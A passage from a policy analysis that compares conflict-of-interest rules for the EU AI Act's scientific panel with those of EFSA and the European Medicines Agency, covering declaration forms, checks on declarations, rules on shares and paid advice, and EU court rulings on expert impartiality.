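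That leniency would make less sense when a question affects every large developer. A drug company may gain when the FDA rejects a competitor's product, but all developers benefit if the panel recommends a narrow definition of systemic risk or undemanding tests. Ties to four of them would then all encourage the same advice. If the members with competitor ties leaned towards approval because they sympathised with the industry, that sympathy could matter more on an AI panel, because much of its work concerns rules for the whole market.

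The drug studies may understate the effect of money in AI. The median financial interest among the FDA members with waivers was $14,500. A former employee's shares in a leading AI company could easily be worth a hundred times as much, and their value might depend partly on how strictly the EU enforces its law. Because FDA members had to vote on the question in front of them, the studies also provide little evidence about bias through silence, which is the more likely problem on the AI panel.

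Researchers are unlikely to measure bias on the AI panel this precisely any time soon. Pham-Kanter had nearly 16,000 votes to work with, and the Commission has not yet reported a single qualified alert. The Commission could at least record votes and recusals alongside declared interests so that researchers can study them later. Until that research exists, it will have to set its rules largely by analogy with panels in other fields.

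A strict exclusion rule would probably cause the greatest loss of expertise in developers' security, the field with the fewest independent specialists. It could lower the panel's competence there as sharply as the 2007 law lowered that of the FDA's committees.

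## What experts must declare and who checks it

Officials can apply an exclusion rule only to interests they know about, and they learn of most of these from a form the expert fills in. The form for the AI panel covers jobs and research grants well but company shares less well, and the checking of experts' answers is weaker than the form itself.

### The AI panel's form

The European Commission probably adapted the form from one it uses for other advisory groups, since the guidance still refers to "the expert group or sub-group in question". Candidates answer yes or no on eight subjects and explain each yes. The Commission rejects applications that lack these explanations.

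| Subject | Period | What candidates declare |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Past five years | Jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and legal representation |
| Influence | Past five years | Taking part in an organisation's internal decisions; voting seats on scientific advisory bodies |
| Research support | Past five years | Grants, sponsorship, fellowships and non-monetary support, to the candidate or the candidate's research institution |
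| Investments | Current | More than €10,000 in one company, or at least 5% of its votes |
| Intellectual property | Current | Patents, trademarks, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect |
| Public positions | Past five years | Opinions or testimony for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or court process; posts in which the candidate represented interests or defended an opinion |
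| Close family | None given | Interests of a spouse, registered partner, child or parent that others could see as undermining the candidate's independence |
| Anything else | None given | Any other fact that others could see in that way |

The form also defines a conflict of interest, which the regulation does not, and ties the definition to the subject of the panel's work, as EFSA does.

The imagined researcher who left OpenAI eighteen months ago would declare her old job and its dates, and her shares if they were worth more than €10,000. The form has no field for her salary or the value of the shares. Because the threshold applies to each company separately, someone with €9,000 in each of five developers would not have to declare any of that €45,000 under that heading.

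The question on public positions is unusual because it covers commitments that involve no money. EFSA's form has no separate question of this kind. Candidates would have to declare any testimony they gave to a parliament on behalf of a developer or a campaign against frontier models. Their answers could help officials balance the panel's opinions.

The family question covers parents and adult children, whether or not they depend on the candidate for money. But it covers a partner who works at Anthropic only if the couple are married or have registered their partnership. Otherwise, the candidate would have to think of mentioning the partner under "anything else".

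Anyone can download the members' biographies and declarations as a single file from the European Commission's page on the panel. The guidance says that technical measures will tell search engines to exclude the forms from their results. This protects relatives named in the forms, but a former colleague who searches for a member's name will probably not find the declaration. The Commission also publishes each form only while the member serves, and its privacy notice limits storage to the panel's term of office, so a court case over a fine could outlast the Commission's record of its advisers' declarations. EFSA, by comparison, keeps declarations for ten years.

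### What EFSA and EMA ask

Experts at EFSA must also state how much of their income comes from each interest. EFSA's 2024 policy requires this because the agency regards payments from organisations with a stake in its work as a main cause of conflicts. The form in the current rules (EFSA, 2025) has four bands: nothing, under 5% of annual earnings, between 5% and 25%, and over 25%.

The bands affect how EFSA classifies an interest. It treats a seat on a company's advisory body as consultancy if the seat brings in more than 5% of the expert's earnings, and as employment above 25%. It also adds up all income from the same organisation. For example, an expert who earns €80,000 a year might receive €12,000 from a food company for an advisory seat and €10,000 for consultancy. Each payment is below 25%, but together they come to 27.5%, so EFSA treats the expert as an employee. On the AI panel's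 form, an expert could describe a €500 reviewing fee and a contract worth half a salary in the same words.

Under the *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), a computer system assigns each expert's declaration one of three levels as soon as it arrives: direct interests, indirect interests or none. Staff then decide which activities the expert may take part in. Direct interests include working for or advising companies, and holding shares or patents. Indirect interests include running a company's clinical trial at a hospital, a company grant to the expert's institution, and direct interests of close family.

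| | AI panel | EFSA | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past jobs and advice | Five years | Five years | Three years |
| Grading of interests | None | Share of annual earnings | Direct, indirect or none |
| Shareholdings | Above €10,000 in one company, or 5% of votes | Any size, unless the expert has no influence over the investment | Any size, except in diversified funds that others manage |
| Family | Spouse or registered partner, children, parents | Spouse or registered partner, and children or parents who depend on the expert financially | Spouse or registered partner, children, parents |

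EMA's three levels let a reader sort thousands of experts quickly, but they are a crude guide to risk. In 2025 the agency began counting a post at a university or hospital as an indirect interest. The number of experts at that level rose from 403 to 971, according to the *European Medicines Agency Annual Report on Independence* (2026), but very few of them faced new restrictions.

### The audit of 2012

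EMA built much of its checking system in 2012 and 2013, when it and EFSA were under political pressure. After press reports of conflicts of interest at several EU agencies, the European Parliament asked the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, to investigate. In May 2012, before the auditors had reported, Parliament postponed its approval, known as discharge, of how EFSA and EMA had spent their 2010 budgets. The agencies had already spent the money, so the delay was mainly a public rebuke.

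MEPs voted 321 to 306 to delay approval of EFSA's budget. The European Parliament's *2010 discharge* summary cites reports that the chair of EFSA's Management Board had direct links to the food industry. The vote on EMA was 340 to 268, according to the European Parliament. Its summary on EMA records that it also told the agency to set up "a genuine mechanism" for scrutinising declarations. Monica Macovei, the MEP who led the work, warned that badly managed conflicts of interest could waste public money and weaken citizens' trust. EFSA replied that it took note of the decision and remained committed to transparency (FoodNavigator, *MEPs delay EFSA budget approval over conflict of interest and spending concerns*, 2012).

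The European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies*, published in autumn 2012, concluded that none of the four agencies it covered (EFSA, EMA and the EU agencies for chemicals and aviation safety) managed conflicts adequately. EFSA and EMA had the most advanced systems, and FoodNavigator's headline called EFSA the *Best of a bad bunch* (2012). The aviation agency did not even collect declarations from its experts.

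The auditors found that the agencies did not adequately screen candidates before appointing them, did not always assess declared interests properly, and either had no procedure for dealing with false declarations or lacked objective criteria for applying one. In its reply, EMA listed changes it had already made, including publishing all experts' declarations and introducing a "breach of trust" procedure in April 2012. The reply does not contradict these findings, because the auditors finished their fieldwork in October 2011 and did not evaluate anything later.

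The consultancy Economisti Associati later evaluated EFSA's rules for the years 2018 to 2022. Its *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence* found that the frequent and severe criticism of earlier years had stopped, and attributed much of this improvement to a stricter policy from 2017. However, public trust in the EU food safety system had not risen. At EMA, an internal audit in 2024 recommended clearer internal guidance on breaches of trust.

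For the AI panel, the Commission collects declarations before it appoints anyone, as the auditors recommended. They also recommended setting clear and objective criteria for assessing the declarations. EFSA publishes a table of which interests are compatible with which roles, but the guidance for the AI panel lets officials decide how to respond, "depending on the specific circumstances".

### How the agencies check declarations

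At EFSA, an officer from the scientific side assesses each expert's declaration against the published table, and the legal department then confirms or corrects the result. Experts must report any change within 45 days. At the start of each meeting they also declare aloud any new interest that affects the agenda, and EFSA records it in the minutes.

In 2025 EFSA processed 3,089 declarations from scientific experts and found eight conflicts, four of them in pesticides (EFSA, 2026). It excluded the eight experts from the groups concerned. One conflict in nearly 400 declarations could mean that people with obvious conflicts do not apply, or that some experts leave out the interests that would disqualify them. Only checks on the declarations themselves can help distinguish these explanations.

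EFSA tests a random sample of experts' declarations twice a year. In 2025 it checked 30 experts and found every declaration complete. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a clean sample of 30 would not be surprising even if almost one declaration in ten were incomplete. The results were much worse among applicants for EFSA's grants and contracts. EFSA checked 28 of their individual declarations for completeness, and 14 left something out, such as a job, a consultancy or a research project. None of the omissions concealed a conflict.

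The method also limits what the checks can find. Economisti Associati questioned the effectiveness of EFSA's checks, which compared declarations with documents such as the expert's CV and did not use outside sources. It counted only six serious omissions in five years. Under the 2025 rules EFSA can also demand an expert's tax declaration, which would reveal fees and dividends, but its report on that year's checks mentions no case where it did.

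Before a new expert starts work, staff at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) compare the expert's declaration with their CV to see whether the dates match and each interest is in the right section. They did this for all 934 new experts in 2025 and found errors in 46 declarations, or 4.9%. In 15 of these, the expert had listed recent work for a drug or device company on the CV but left it out of the declaration. EMA had the experts correct their forms.

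EMA then checks a sample of members after meetings. It picked 225 at random from meetings held between May and December 2025 and made 23 findings. In 17 cases, an expert's declaration did not match their CV or another version of the declaration, and EMA should have asked the expert to explain. In two others, staff had relied on an outdated form. EMA reported that none of these errors had let someone with a competing interest take part when they should not have.

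According to the European Commission's privacy notice for the AI panel, the AI Office checks for possible conflicts during selection by looking at publicly available information, such as publications. This has an advantage over EFSA's method, because scientific papers often name the company that paid for the work or employed a co-author. But the notice covers only selection and appointment, so it does not provide for checking the declarations that members update during their two-year terms.

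The agencies' figures give a rough idea of how many errors to expect. Like EMA's new experts, members of the AI panel were completing their form for the first time. At EMA's error rate, about three of the 60 declarations would have needed correcting. At the rate EFSA found among grant and contract applicants, who may also have been unfamiliar with its form, 30 would have. Most of the errors would probably be harmless, but the Commission could compare 60 forms with 60 CVs in a few days. It would not need a new law, since the AI Act already requires the AI Office to set up procedures to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

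### What happens after an omission

EFSA and EMA set different thresholds for misconduct. At EFSA, leaving out any interest that would have produced a conflict is a breach, even if the expert forgot. Intent affects only the penalty, which also depends on the importance of the interest, its share of the expert's earnings and the expert's role. EFSA can reprimand the expert, suspend them for six months to a year, or dismiss them and bar them from its work for up to ten years. If it suspends or dismisses an expert, it must also review the opinions they helped write.

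Under the European Medicines Agency's *Breach of trust procedure for competing interests and disclosure of confidential information* (2025), the agency (EMA) writes to the expert about an undeclared interest, and the expert has 14 days to explain. EMA opens a formal case only if the omission looks intentional or grossly negligent. A special board then hears the expert, shares its draft findings and decides on a penalty. The expert can appeal to the executive director within 14 days and should have an answer within 21. EMA can review past assessments whether or not it opens a case.

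EMA and EFSA count breaches of trust differently, which affects their yearly figures. In 2025 EMA investigated two experts who had failed to declare interests that were incompatible with their work for it. One had a financial interest in the industry and the other was a current consultant to a drug company. One gave up the interest and the other stopped working for the agency. EMA opened no breach-of-trust procedure because it concluded that neither had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. EFSA would have counted both omissions as breaches. An agency can therefore report no breaches of trust in a year when experts failed to declare disqualifying interests.

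The AI panel's call for experts mentions dismissal but not reprimand, suspension or review of a dismissed member's past advice. If dismissal is the only penalty, officials may be reluctant to act on a moderate omission, especially by a member whose skills are hard to replace.

### What the form may miss in AI

Food and drug regulators designed their disclosure forms mainly around salaries, fees, grants and shares. Experts who have worked with AI developers may have ties that don't fit these categories well, the most important of which is probably unsold equity in private companies.

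A researcher might own no OpenAI shares but have options to buy 5,000 of them at €10 each. If investors last paid €60 a share, those options are worth €250,000 on paper. The AI panel's form refers to "investments" and offers two boxes, "Shares" and "Other stock". She could honestly conclude that options she has not used are neither. EMA avoids this doubt by naming stock options, warrants and restricted stock units (promises of shares at a later date). The Commission could copy that list.

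The €10,000 threshold is also hard to apply to shares in a private company, which have no daily market price. The form does not specify whether candidates should use the price in the last funding round, a tax valuation or what a buyer would pay today. The choice will rarely matter for someone with years of equity from a leading developer, but it could for someone with a small stake in a start-up. EFSA avoids this problem because its experts declare holdings of any size.

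Adding EFSA's question about earnings would not solve the problem, because EFSA's definition of annual earnings includes dividends but not gains on shares the expert still holds. The researcher could truthfully tick 0% while holding equity worth many years of her university salary.

Checks are unlikely to find undeclared equity, but the company that granted it has a record of who holds it. If a researcher left her OpenAI stock options off the form, OpenAI could keep quiet while she helped to examine its models, then raise the omission in court if the Commission fined the company.

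The form's question on research support includes non-monetary help, so it covers free computing credits better than EFSA's definition, which is limited to financial support. But the form does not ask for amounts. A team with €2,000 of credits and a team whose whole research programme runs on a developer's servers would both answer yes, and only a careful description would show the difference.

Early access to models is harder to classify. A developer may let selected researchers test a model before its release, which gives them a head start on results that others will want to read. The developer doesn't pay them, and a candidate might regard the arrangement as research support, as a professional relationship or as neither. But the developer can end it at any time, so a researcher who depends on it has a reason to avoid annoying the company. On a panel that is most likely to fail by staying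 silent, this could matter as much as a grant. Candidates would not have to classify the access if they were asked directly, "Does any provider give you or your employer access to models it has not released?"

None of the eight subjects covers agreements not to criticise a former employer. A departing employee might sign one in return for a payment or to keep her equity, and signing an alert about that company's model could then cost her money. She might disclose the agreement under the "anything else" question, but not if it also forbids her to mention it. In that case a better form would not be enough, and the Commission would have to ask former staff of developers to obtain a written release before it appointed them.

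## Which current interests bar an expert from a panel

EFSA, EMA and the Commission broadly agree that nobody should judge an industry while working for it, but they disagree about shares and paid advice. EFSA and EMA bar anyone who owns shares in a company their work affects, but both leave some room for people who advise such companies. The Commission bars paid advisers to AI providers but does not ban share ownership.

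### EFSA's ban on industry jobs and investments

EFSA calls its rule on industry jobs and investments "a red line". An expert cannot join any of the agency's panels or working groups while she works for, or owns part of, a business that EFSA's scientific output affects directly or indirectly. The size of the investment and the subject of the job make no difference. One share worth €40 bars her just as a holding of €400,000 would, and a chemist at a company that makes sweeteners could not join the panel on animal health.

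EFSA's detailed rules define employment to include part-time work, unpaid work and self-employment. The agency can make exceptions for some other conflicts when it finds no suitable alternative, but never for a current industry job or investment.

Under a flat ban, experts know before they apply whether they qualify, and officials never have to guess how much money would sway someone. A €40 share would probably sway nobody, but an expert who owns one can sell it, and EFSA imposes no waiting period on former shareholders. The agency loses more experts to the ban on jobs, because few scientists would leave a company for a part-time seat on a panel.

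The ban also covers people who work for industry associations, lobbying organisations and other bodies that companies fund. EFSA's 2024 policy applies the same approach to non-governmental organisations, on the view that a campaign group can want a particular result as much as a company does. However, the detailed rules don't name non-governmental organisations and cover them only if they count as lobbying organisations. An employee of a charity that does research but no lobbying might therefore face a milder test, in which EFSA asks whether the job overlaps with the panel's work.

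EFSA applies that milder test to paid advice, company board seats and places on scientific advisory bodies. A toxicologist who advises a maker of food packaging cannot join the panel that assesses packaging materials. She could join or even chair the panel on plant health, but would have to step aside from any agenda item that concerned her client.

EFSA does not count jobs at public institutions, such as most European universities, as conflicts if the work serves the public interest. The one exception is for people who decide how to manage the risks that a panel assesses. For example, a ministry official who decides on pesticide approvals cannot sit on the panel that judges how dangerous pesticides are.

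The exemption for universities leaves a gap. Testbiotech's *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* (2024) examined the declarations of interest of EFSA's newly appointed panel on genetically modified organisms. The campaign group found that many members helped to develop engineered plants, and that some had links to industry and were lobbying for looser rules. A professor can do this development work entirely at a public university, without a company job or shares. If she holds a patent on one of the plants, EFSA lets her join the panel but normally excludes her when that plant is on the agenda. EFSA has no comparable restriction on experts who generally believe the technology is safe. An AI panel made up largely of people who study or build models will face the same problem.

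### The dispute over Diána Bánáti

A ban on company interests alone would not have applied to the best-known conflict of interest in EFSA's history. Diána Bánáti, a Hungarian food scientist, chaired the Management Board, which appoints EFSA's panel members. She was also a director of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a non-profit that gets much of its money from food and chemical companies. In September 2010 José Bové, a French Green member of the European Parliament, publicised her ILSI role and called for her to resign. She gave up her ILSI position instead, and in October the Management Board re-elected her as chair.

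The dispute resumed in May 2012, when Bánáti accepted a job as executive and scientific director of ILSI Europe. EFSA considered the two roles incompatible, and she left its board. In the same week, the European Parliament postponed its approval of the agency's 2010 accounts.

Bánáti's defenders could point out that ILSI describes itself as a scientific organisation that does no lobbying, and that EFSA's board does not write scientific opinions. Her critics replied that companies funded ILSI's work and that the board chose the people who wrote the opinions. Her ILSI post alone gave opponents of EFSA's decisions a reason to distrust them, even without proof that she had favoured a company.

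EFSA was already tightening its rules in March 2012, when FoodNavigator's *EFSA to implement updated rules on conflicts of interest* reported that new rules on declarations would apply to board members and outside contractors as well as scientific experts and staff.

Under the present rules, Bánáti's 2012 job at ILSI would bar her from every EFSA panel because companies fund ILSI. Her earlier seat on ILSI's board would probably count as a managerial role, which EFSA would compare with the work of the panel she wanted to join. But the ban does not apply to EFSA's Management Board. According to EFSA, the executive director assesses board members' interests on the advice of an ethics adviser, and can exclude a member from a discussion or vote. If a serious conflict remains, the board can ask for the member's replacement. A chair in Bánáti's position would be assessed by an executive director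 whom her own board had appointed.

Her move to ILSI also shows that a conflict can begin before a new job does. EMA requires committee members to report a planned job with a company at once, even if they have not signed a contract, and stops their work for the agency from that day. Members of the AI panel must also report "upcoming activities", but the European Commission does not specify what happens after they do.

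### EMA's table of interests and roles

EMA's restrictions depend on the expert's role. Its table for drug companies covers every combination of six roles, eight types of interest, and whether the interest is current or ended within the past three years. The table below is a simplified excerpt covering three roles and only the current interests that experts hold personally.

| Current interest | Committee chair | Committee member | Advisory group member |
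|---|---|---|---|
| Job at a drug company | No | No | No |
| Advice on a company's general strategy | No | No | No |
| Advice on a particular drug | No | No | Yes, except on that drug and others for the same condition |
| Shares in a drug company | No | No | No |
| Running a company's clinical trial | No | Yes, except on that drug and others for the same condition | Yes, except on that drug and others for the same condition |

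An employee of a drug company cannot take any of the roles, whatever her job there. A cancer specialist with a current contract to advise a company on a lung cancer drug cannot join the committee that recommends which drugs to approve. She can sit on an advisory group, whose answers the committee may reject, as long as she takes no part in work on that drug or any other lung cancer drug. Because the restriction covers rival drugs too, EMA does not have to work out whether an adviser would favour her client or harm its competitors.

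A hospital doctor who runs a trial of the same drug for the company faces fewer restrictions than the adviser. She can be a full member of the committee and vote on diabetes treatments, but she must stay out of everything to do with lung cancer drugs. EMA does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that the company pays the adviser for her opinion, while the doctor mostly carries out a study to a fixed plan. Another likely reason is that many leading specialists run company trials, so EMA would lose much of its expertise if it excluded them all.

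EMA's approach works because drugs fall into groups by disease. A lung cancer specialist with one client can still do useful work on breast cancer. The most advanced AI models compete with each other at almost every task, so an equivalent rule for AI would bar someone who advised Anthropic on Claude from reviewing GPT and Gemini as well, leaving her little to do on a panel that concentrates on such models. EMA's middle category, in which an expert serves but avoids certain products, might suit a specialist in AI for medical scans better than a specialist in frontier models.

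### The AI panel's independence clause

The European Commission's regulation on the AI panel bars members, throughout their two-year term, from being employed by a provider or having a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

The grammar leaves it somewhat unclear whether those last words apply only to contracts or also to jobs. If they apply only to contracts, any job with a provider disqualifies an expert. If they also apply to jobs, the Commission could accept an employee whose work had no bearing on the panel's. The second reading seems lax, but it would matter to university staff, because some universities are providers.

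The European Commission's call for candidates ruled out anyone employed by a provider or "in a contractual relationship with" one, either on the day they applied or at any time during their term. Taken literally, this would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, because they have a contract with OpenAI. It would also exclude researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement to test an unreleased model without pay, and former employees who are still bound to keep company secrets, as most are. The panel includes at least two former OpenAI employees, so the Commission probably does not read the phrase this literally.

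The qualifier in the regulation is therefore useful, since it separates a €20 subscription from a consultancy. But it also gives officials discretion that EFSA's staff do not have over jobs and investments, because the regulation does not explain when a contract "could affect" independence. An expert paid €2,000 for a day of adversarial testing could reasonably argue that the sum was too small to influence her, and an official might reasonably disagree.

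The difference between the call and the regulation could matter if a member signed a contract during her term. The Commission's call set the conditions for joining, but the power to dismiss members comes from the regulation. A member facing dismissal could argue that her contract was too minor to affect her independence, even though the same contract would have disqualified her as a candidate. The panel's rules of procedure, which must include rules for applying the independence requirements, could settle this by listing acceptable contracts.

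The call also leaves a smaller gap, because it covers only interests held on the day of application or during the term. Applications closed in September 2025 and the appointments came in June 2026, so someone could have advised a developer during the winter and finished in May. The Commission would have learned of this only from the updated declaration that candidates had to give before appointment.

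Neither text bans experts from owning shares. The Commission's guidance tells candidates that declaring an investment above the €10,000 threshold does not automatically disqualify them. If officials decide that the shares create a conflict, the Commission can reject the candidate or appoint her with restrictions, such as excluding her from certain meetings, drafting work or votes.

A former OpenAI employee with unexercised stock options could not apply under the call's literal wording, because she still has a contract with the company. A colleague who had already turned the same options into shares could apply, even though their financial interests in OpenAI would be almost identical.

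The Commission could also argue that large shareholdings disqualify an expert even without a specific ban. The AI Act itself requires independence from any provider, and the rule on jobs and contracts may be only a minimum. An expert with €2 million in OpenAI shares is not independent of OpenAI in any ordinary sense. Publishing a limit would be fairer to candidates than leaving them to guess how officials will apply the general principle.

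### One professor under three sets of rules

Suppose a professor at a public university has a salary of €80,000, owns €15,000 of shares in one AI developer, and earns €8,000 a year advising another on how to test a new model. To compare the three systems, we can assume she has the same ties to food companies when applying to EFSA and to drug companies when applying to EMA.

| | EFSA | EMA | AI panel |
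|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000 of shares | Cannot serve | Cannot serve | Must declare them; officials decide |
| €8,000 a year for advice | Cannot join a panel that covers the subject | Can join only an advisory group, with no work on that drug or others for the same condition | Cannot serve |
| Easiest way to qualify | Sell the shares and join a panel on another subject | Sell the shares and join an advisory group | End the contract before applying |

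Her advisory fee is about 9% of her €88,000 in total earnings, so EFSA treats it as occasional consultancy and compares the work with the panel's subject. If the fee rose above about €26,700, it would exceed 25% of her earnings, and EFSA would treat her as an industry employee and exclude her from every panel.

At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), an expert who helps a company plan its research in general cannot take any role. If she advises on only one drug, she can join the advisory groups once she has sold her shares.

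The Commission would require her to give up the contract, which EFSA and EMA might let her keep, but would let her keep the shares, which both agencies would make her sell. If Commission officials were worried about the shares, they could exclude her from work on that developer.

The votes on American drug committees give some support to the Commission's strictness about advisory work, since members who had sat only on the sponsor's advisory board leaned most strongly towards its drug. The call is also stricter than Zenner wanted, because it rejects individuals with contracts even if the panel as a whole is balanced.

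The lack of a limit on shares is harder to defend, because the same rule applies to small and large holdings. If a ruling cut the developer's share price by 10%, the professor would lose €1,500, which is unlikely to change her advice, but a former employee with €1.5 million in shares would lose €150,000. EFSA and EMA avoid the problem by making everyone sell, which is easy for people who own shares in listed companies. But shares in a private developer may be impossible to sell without the company's consent or before a buyer appears. A complete ban could therefore exclude a specialist in developers' security for reasons outside her control, so the Commission would need a separate rule for shares that cannot be sold, such as excluding their owner from all work on that company and its main competitors.

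### Who counts as a provider

The clause on jobs and contracts applies to providers of "AI systems" as well as providers of general-purpose models, so it covers far more organisations than OpenAI and its rivals. Under the AI Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even free of charge. A bank with its own customer chatbot or a university that builds a tutoring system for its students can be a provider.

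The Act gives research some protection because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Springlex, *Article 68 Scientific panel of independent experts*). A university therefore does not become a provider by training a language model for its own experiments, but it may become one if it releases the model for anyone to use, as many academic groups want to do.

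Most of the panel's members work in academia, according to the European Commission. Many of these members could not serve if the call's wording applied literally and every university with a public AI tool counted as a provider. The Commission presumably ignores such cases or thinks a university job does not affect independence, but explaining its reasoning before a company raises the point in court would be safer.

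EFSA and EMA have already dealt with similar problems. EFSA exempts public-interest work at institutions that get more than half their budget from public bodies. This would cover most European universities but not a private one funded by fees and donations. EMA looks at the part of the institution involved. A university unit that makes medicines can count as a drug company, while the rest of the university does not. Staff outside the unit can serve on EMA's committees but take no part in decisions about their own university's products. The AI panel could easily copy EMA's rule. A law professor whose computer science colleagues had released a model would keep her seat and step aside if the panel discussed that model.

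The clause is also too narrow in some ways. A venture capital fund that owns a tenth of Anthropic is not a provider if it develops no AI of its own. Neither is a consultancy that helps developers comply with the AI Act or a trade association that lobbies for them. Their employees would have to declare their jobs, but the clause would not exclude them. EMA covers many such cases by treating companies that control a drug company, and consultancies that help with approval applications, as drug companies.

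An AI expert who ran a research institute that developers jointly funded would be in much the same position as Bánáti at ILSI. EFSA would exclude her from its panels, but under the AI panel's clause she could serve if the institute put no AI system of its own on the market, though officials might still reject her after reading her declaration. The Commission could close most of this gap by extending the clause to organisations that providers control or mainly fund, and to those that represent providers. ICCL suggested that if the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts, it should consider those with conflicts for the Advisory Forum instead.

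## What EU courts require of expert panels

The Commission's rules for the AI panel leave officials to decide how much a shareholding or a small contract matters. EU judges can overrule such decisions when a company challenges a measure that rests on experts' advice. The Court of Justice did so in 2024 in a case about the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) experts, and its reasoning would probably extend to the AI panel. A company does not have to prove that an expert was biased. The expert's ties to a competitor can be enough to undermine a decision against the company. But the Court accepts that regulators need good experts, and in 2023 it protected the place of university hospital staff on EMA's panels.

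### Objective impartiality

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions and bodies to handle each person's affairs impartially, and companies can rely on it too. The right has two parts. Subjective impartiality means that nobody working on a case may show bias or personal prejudice. Objective impartiality means that the institution must "offer sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt as to any bias", as the Court of Justice of the European Union put it in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024).

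Under the second part, an institution can break the law even if everyone involved behaved perfectly. The Commission could be at fault for letting the imagined researcher with OpenAI shares help judge OpenAI, even if she was scrupulously fair. The Court had already applied this principle to EMA's committee for human medicines in 2019, when it held that a member's overlapping functions could compromise the committee however the member behaved.

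The word "legitimate" limits the test much as "reasonably" limits EFSA's definition of a conflict, because a company's suspicion needs an objective basis. The test also applies when the Commission punishes companies. The Court cited a 2023 judgment for the test's wording, in a case that the bank HSBC had brought over a cartel decision. A developer facing a fine under the AI Act could therefore presumably rely on the test.

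### Pharma Mar and the university hospital

In 2016 the Spanish company Pharma Mar applied to sell Aplidin, a treatment for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. EMA's committee advised against approval because the company had not adequately shown that the drug was safe and effective. Pharma Mar asked for a re-examination, and the committee consulted its oncology advisory group, which met with eleven experts and two patient representatives. The committee upheld its opinion, and the Commission refused the drug in July 2018.

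Two of the eleven experts, including the meeting's chair, worked at a university hospital that controlled a cell therapy centre. The centre made medicines, and nobody disputed that it counted as a pharmaceutical company. EMA's policy barred employees of pharmaceutical companies and treated any organisation that controlled one as a pharmaceutical company too. In 2020 the General Court, which hears such challenges first, concluded that the two experts were in effect industry employees and annulled the refusal.

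Germany and Estonia appealed, but the Commission and EMA did not. The Court of Justice of the European Union set the General Court's ruling aside in its *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (2023). It began with the text of EMA's policy, which exempted research organisations, "including universities", from the definition of a pharmaceutical company. The word "including" left the list open, and the Court added university hospitals because they combine care, teaching and research and do not market medicines.

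The Court then asked whether a hospital loses the exemption when it controls a drug-making unit. If it did, the exemption would have very little effect, because a small number of staff could make a whole hospital count as a drug company. Estonia's only university hospital, in Tartu, had 4,656 staff, of whom four made medicines. The Charité in Berlin had 20,900, of whom at most a hundred worked in its commercial manufacturing units.

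EU law requires EMA to reconcile its experts' impartiality with the need for the best possible scientific advice, and gives it wide discretion in how to do so. According to the documents before the Court, staff of universities and their hospitals are the most important part of EMA's network of experts. The Court feared that a blanket exclusion would leave EMA short of specialists, above all in rare diseases and advanced therapies. People who work for or collaborate with such an institution's drug-making unit remain barred.

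One of the two experts had helped to develop rivals to Aplidin. The Court did not decide whether that was a conflict of interest and sent the case back to the General Court, so nearly five years after Pharma Mar was refused, it still had no final ruling on whether the refusal was lawful.

### D & A Pharma and the experts with rival clients

The French company D & A Pharma applied in 2018 to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. EMA's committee advised against approval, and did so again on re-examination after consulting a specially convened expert group. The Commission refused to authorise the drug in July 2020. D & A Pharma objected to two members of the group. Expert A had advised the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen on particular products. Expert B was the principal investigator in a European late-stage trial of AD 04, another company's treatment for alcohol dependence.

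The General Court rejected the complaint in 2022. It reasoned that the group had reached its conclusions collectively, that neither expert had led the group, and that the company could not identify any statement by either expert that suggested bias. It also found that EMA's policy allowed both experts to serve. The court did not consider AD 04 a rival of Hopveus, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for people who wanted to stop.

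The Court of Justice disagreed on every point. The group's discussions were confidential, so D & A Pharma could not find out what either expert had said. Any member can have considerable influence on such a group, whether or not they lead it, and reaching a conclusion collectively does not remove that influence or the doubts it raises. One member's conflict of interest is therefore a serious defect in the whole procedure.

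In deciding whether the two drugs were rivals, the General Court should have considered all the relevant factors, including how doctors would use them. A doctor might move the same patient from one drug to the other as the symptoms changed, so two products can be rivals even if their makers aim them at slightly different patients.

The Court also criticised how the General Court had read EMA's 2016 policy, which allowed the investigator in a drug trial to join an advisory group's discussion of that drug and required her to leave only for the final deliberations and vote. The General Court had inferred that she could sit on a group assessing a rival drug. The Court of Justice found that reading incompatible with objective impartiality, because the company sponsoring her trial could gain a lot if the rival drug was refused. It said the same of consultants on a single drug. EMA may relax the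 impartiality requirement somewhat to secure expertise, but its restrictions must be in proportion to the expert's interest, and it may not weaken them "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available".

The policy remained in force because D & A Pharma had not challenged its legality. The Court told EMA to interpret and apply it in line with the Charter, which in practice left the agency little choice but to rewrite it.

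The Court of Justice overturned the General Court's judgment because of the conflicts of interest, but it annulled the refusal of Hopveus solely because EMA had not followed its own published guidelines. EMA had promised in those guidelines that the committee would consult its standing advisory group in the relevant field whenever an applicant asked in good time and gave reasons. D & A Pharma asked for the psychiatry group, but EMA convened a special group instead. An EU body cannot normally depart from rules that it has published. The Court's press release, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), states that a member of the special group had a conflict of interest, but in the judgment the Court never completed its own assessment of whether AD 04 and Hopveus were rivals.

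The Court annulled the refusal but did not grant D & A Pharma an authorisation. It also declined to order EMA to convene the psychiatry group, because EU judges can annul a decision but cannot direct an agency to take a particular step.

### The delay to lecanemab

The ruling affected another drug within days. EMA's neurology advisory group had met on 11 March 2024, three days before the judgment, to discuss lecanemab, an Alzheimer's treatment from Eisai and Biogen. EMA annulled the group's advice and decided to hold a new meeting, and the companies' hearing before the committee, due on 19 March, did not take place (Alzheimer Europe, *Lecanemab deliberations regarding the Marketing Authorisation Application in the EU*, 2024). Eisai said the reasons were procedural and unrelated to the drug. The trade publication Pink Sheet called the ruling's impact "unprecedented" in *Leqembi's EU Approval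 Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024).

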